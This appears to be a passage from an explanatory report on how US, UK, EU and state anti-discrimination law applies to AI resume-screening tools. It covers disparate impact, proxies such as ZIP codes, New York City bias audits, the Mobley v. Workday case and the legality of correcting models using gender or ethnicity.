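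An applicant claiming indirect discrimination can challenge a screening model on its outcomes without showing that it encoded or used ethnicity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at about 40 percent of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. Masking is therefore no defence to an indirect claim, though it may help an employer argue that it used the least harmful method available.

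### Intent and effect in American law

American federal law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages a group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but still loses if it refused to adopt an equally good alternative that disadvantaged the group less.

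A model that picks up a proxy unprompted fits poorly into the first category, because nobody intended it to use the proxy. The closest Supreme Court case is *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), in which a company fired a 62-year-old shortly before his pension was due to vest. The court held that acting on years of service is not age discrimination merely because years of service correlate with age. It left open whether an employer discriminates by age when it targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old.

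If courts treat software the same way, a weight on graduation year that a model learned in training would not by itself be intentional discrimination. An employer that chose graduation year to avoid older applicants would face much greater legal risk. Masking is useful evidence against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not rebut a claim of disparate impact, which depends on results.

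The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, took down its guidance on AI and hiring. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact the lowest priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September. But disparate impact in employment is written into a statute, which a president can't repeal by executive order, so applicants can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws.

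### California, Illinois and New York City

California's rules on automated hiring decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, and they forbid employers to use software or selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, their results, and how the employer responded. An employer that masks its data so thoroughly that it can't compare groups may therefore weaken its defence.

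Since 1 January 2026, Illinois law has forbidden employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, whatever the employer intended. It separately forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes. A ZIP code can suggest an applicant's race because many American neighbourhoods are segregated. The law does not make clear whether an employer is using a ZIP code "as a proxy" when a model learns the association by itself. Deleting ZIP codes avoids that question, but the ban on discriminatory effects still applies to the AI's use of everything else on the resume.

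New York City has enforced its audit law since July 2023. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool, masked or not, must have an independent auditor examine it no more than a year before use, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, by ethnicity and by combinations of the two, and divides each by the rate of the most successful group. The city does not accept inferred demographic data in these audits, so an auditor couldn't use such data as Kaya and Bogers did in Denmark. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't cover age or disability.

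In December 2025 another executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these rules may face lawsuits.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit about screening software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His resume named Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test. He argues that Workday's software disadvantaged him because of his race, age and disability.

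In July 2024 a federal court in California let the disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. It reasoned that employers had delegated part of their traditional role of rejecting applicants to Workday, so Workday could be liable as their agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

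Workday denies the claims and says its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics. That may well be true and would be a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination, but it only weakly answers the claims that survived, because a model can produce a disparity without identifying anyone's race or age. In these rulings, the court decided only which claims could continue, not whether the software discriminated.

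### Using the characteristic to correct a model

Whether an employer may use gender or ethnicity to correct a model depends on the stage of the process. American law is strictest about changing results. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A resume score probably counts as such a test, in which case the law forbids the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues favour.

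An employer can be liable for a hiring stage that disadvantages a protected group, even if the final results show no disadvantage to that group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test. The employer then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue.

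Changing a hiring model's design before it is used is legally safer than discarding its results afterward. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. But the court also said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By analogy, a developer should be able to compare several models on past data and deploy the one with the smallest disparity, but would have a much weaker legal case for throwing out a live shortlist.

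British and EU law also limit preferences for individual candidates. A British employer may favour a candidate from a disadvantaged group over an equally qualified one, but not as an automatic policy. The Court of Justice took a similar position in the 1990s. It rejected an automatic tie-break in favour of women in *Kalanke*, but accepted one in *Marschall* that allowed for individual circumstances.

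Pope and Sydnor's method, which trains a model with gender and then gives everyone the same gender value when scoring, fits these rules better than separate cut-offs do because no applicant's own gender affects their score. The developer still needs to know the gender of past applicants. Using the method for ethnicity would require their ethnicity data, which raises the data protection problem again. In the EU, Article 10(5) is meant to solve that problem for developers of high-risk systems. In Britain, the condition for monitoring equality clearly covers an audit, but it is less clear whether it covers training a model that will go on to score people.

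An employer could have an LLM score each resume once as a woman's and once as a man's, then average the two scores. This treats every applicant identically, so a claim of unequal treatment seems hard to make. If the averaged scores still put women at a disadvantage, however, they could still bring an indirect discrimination or disparate-impact claim.
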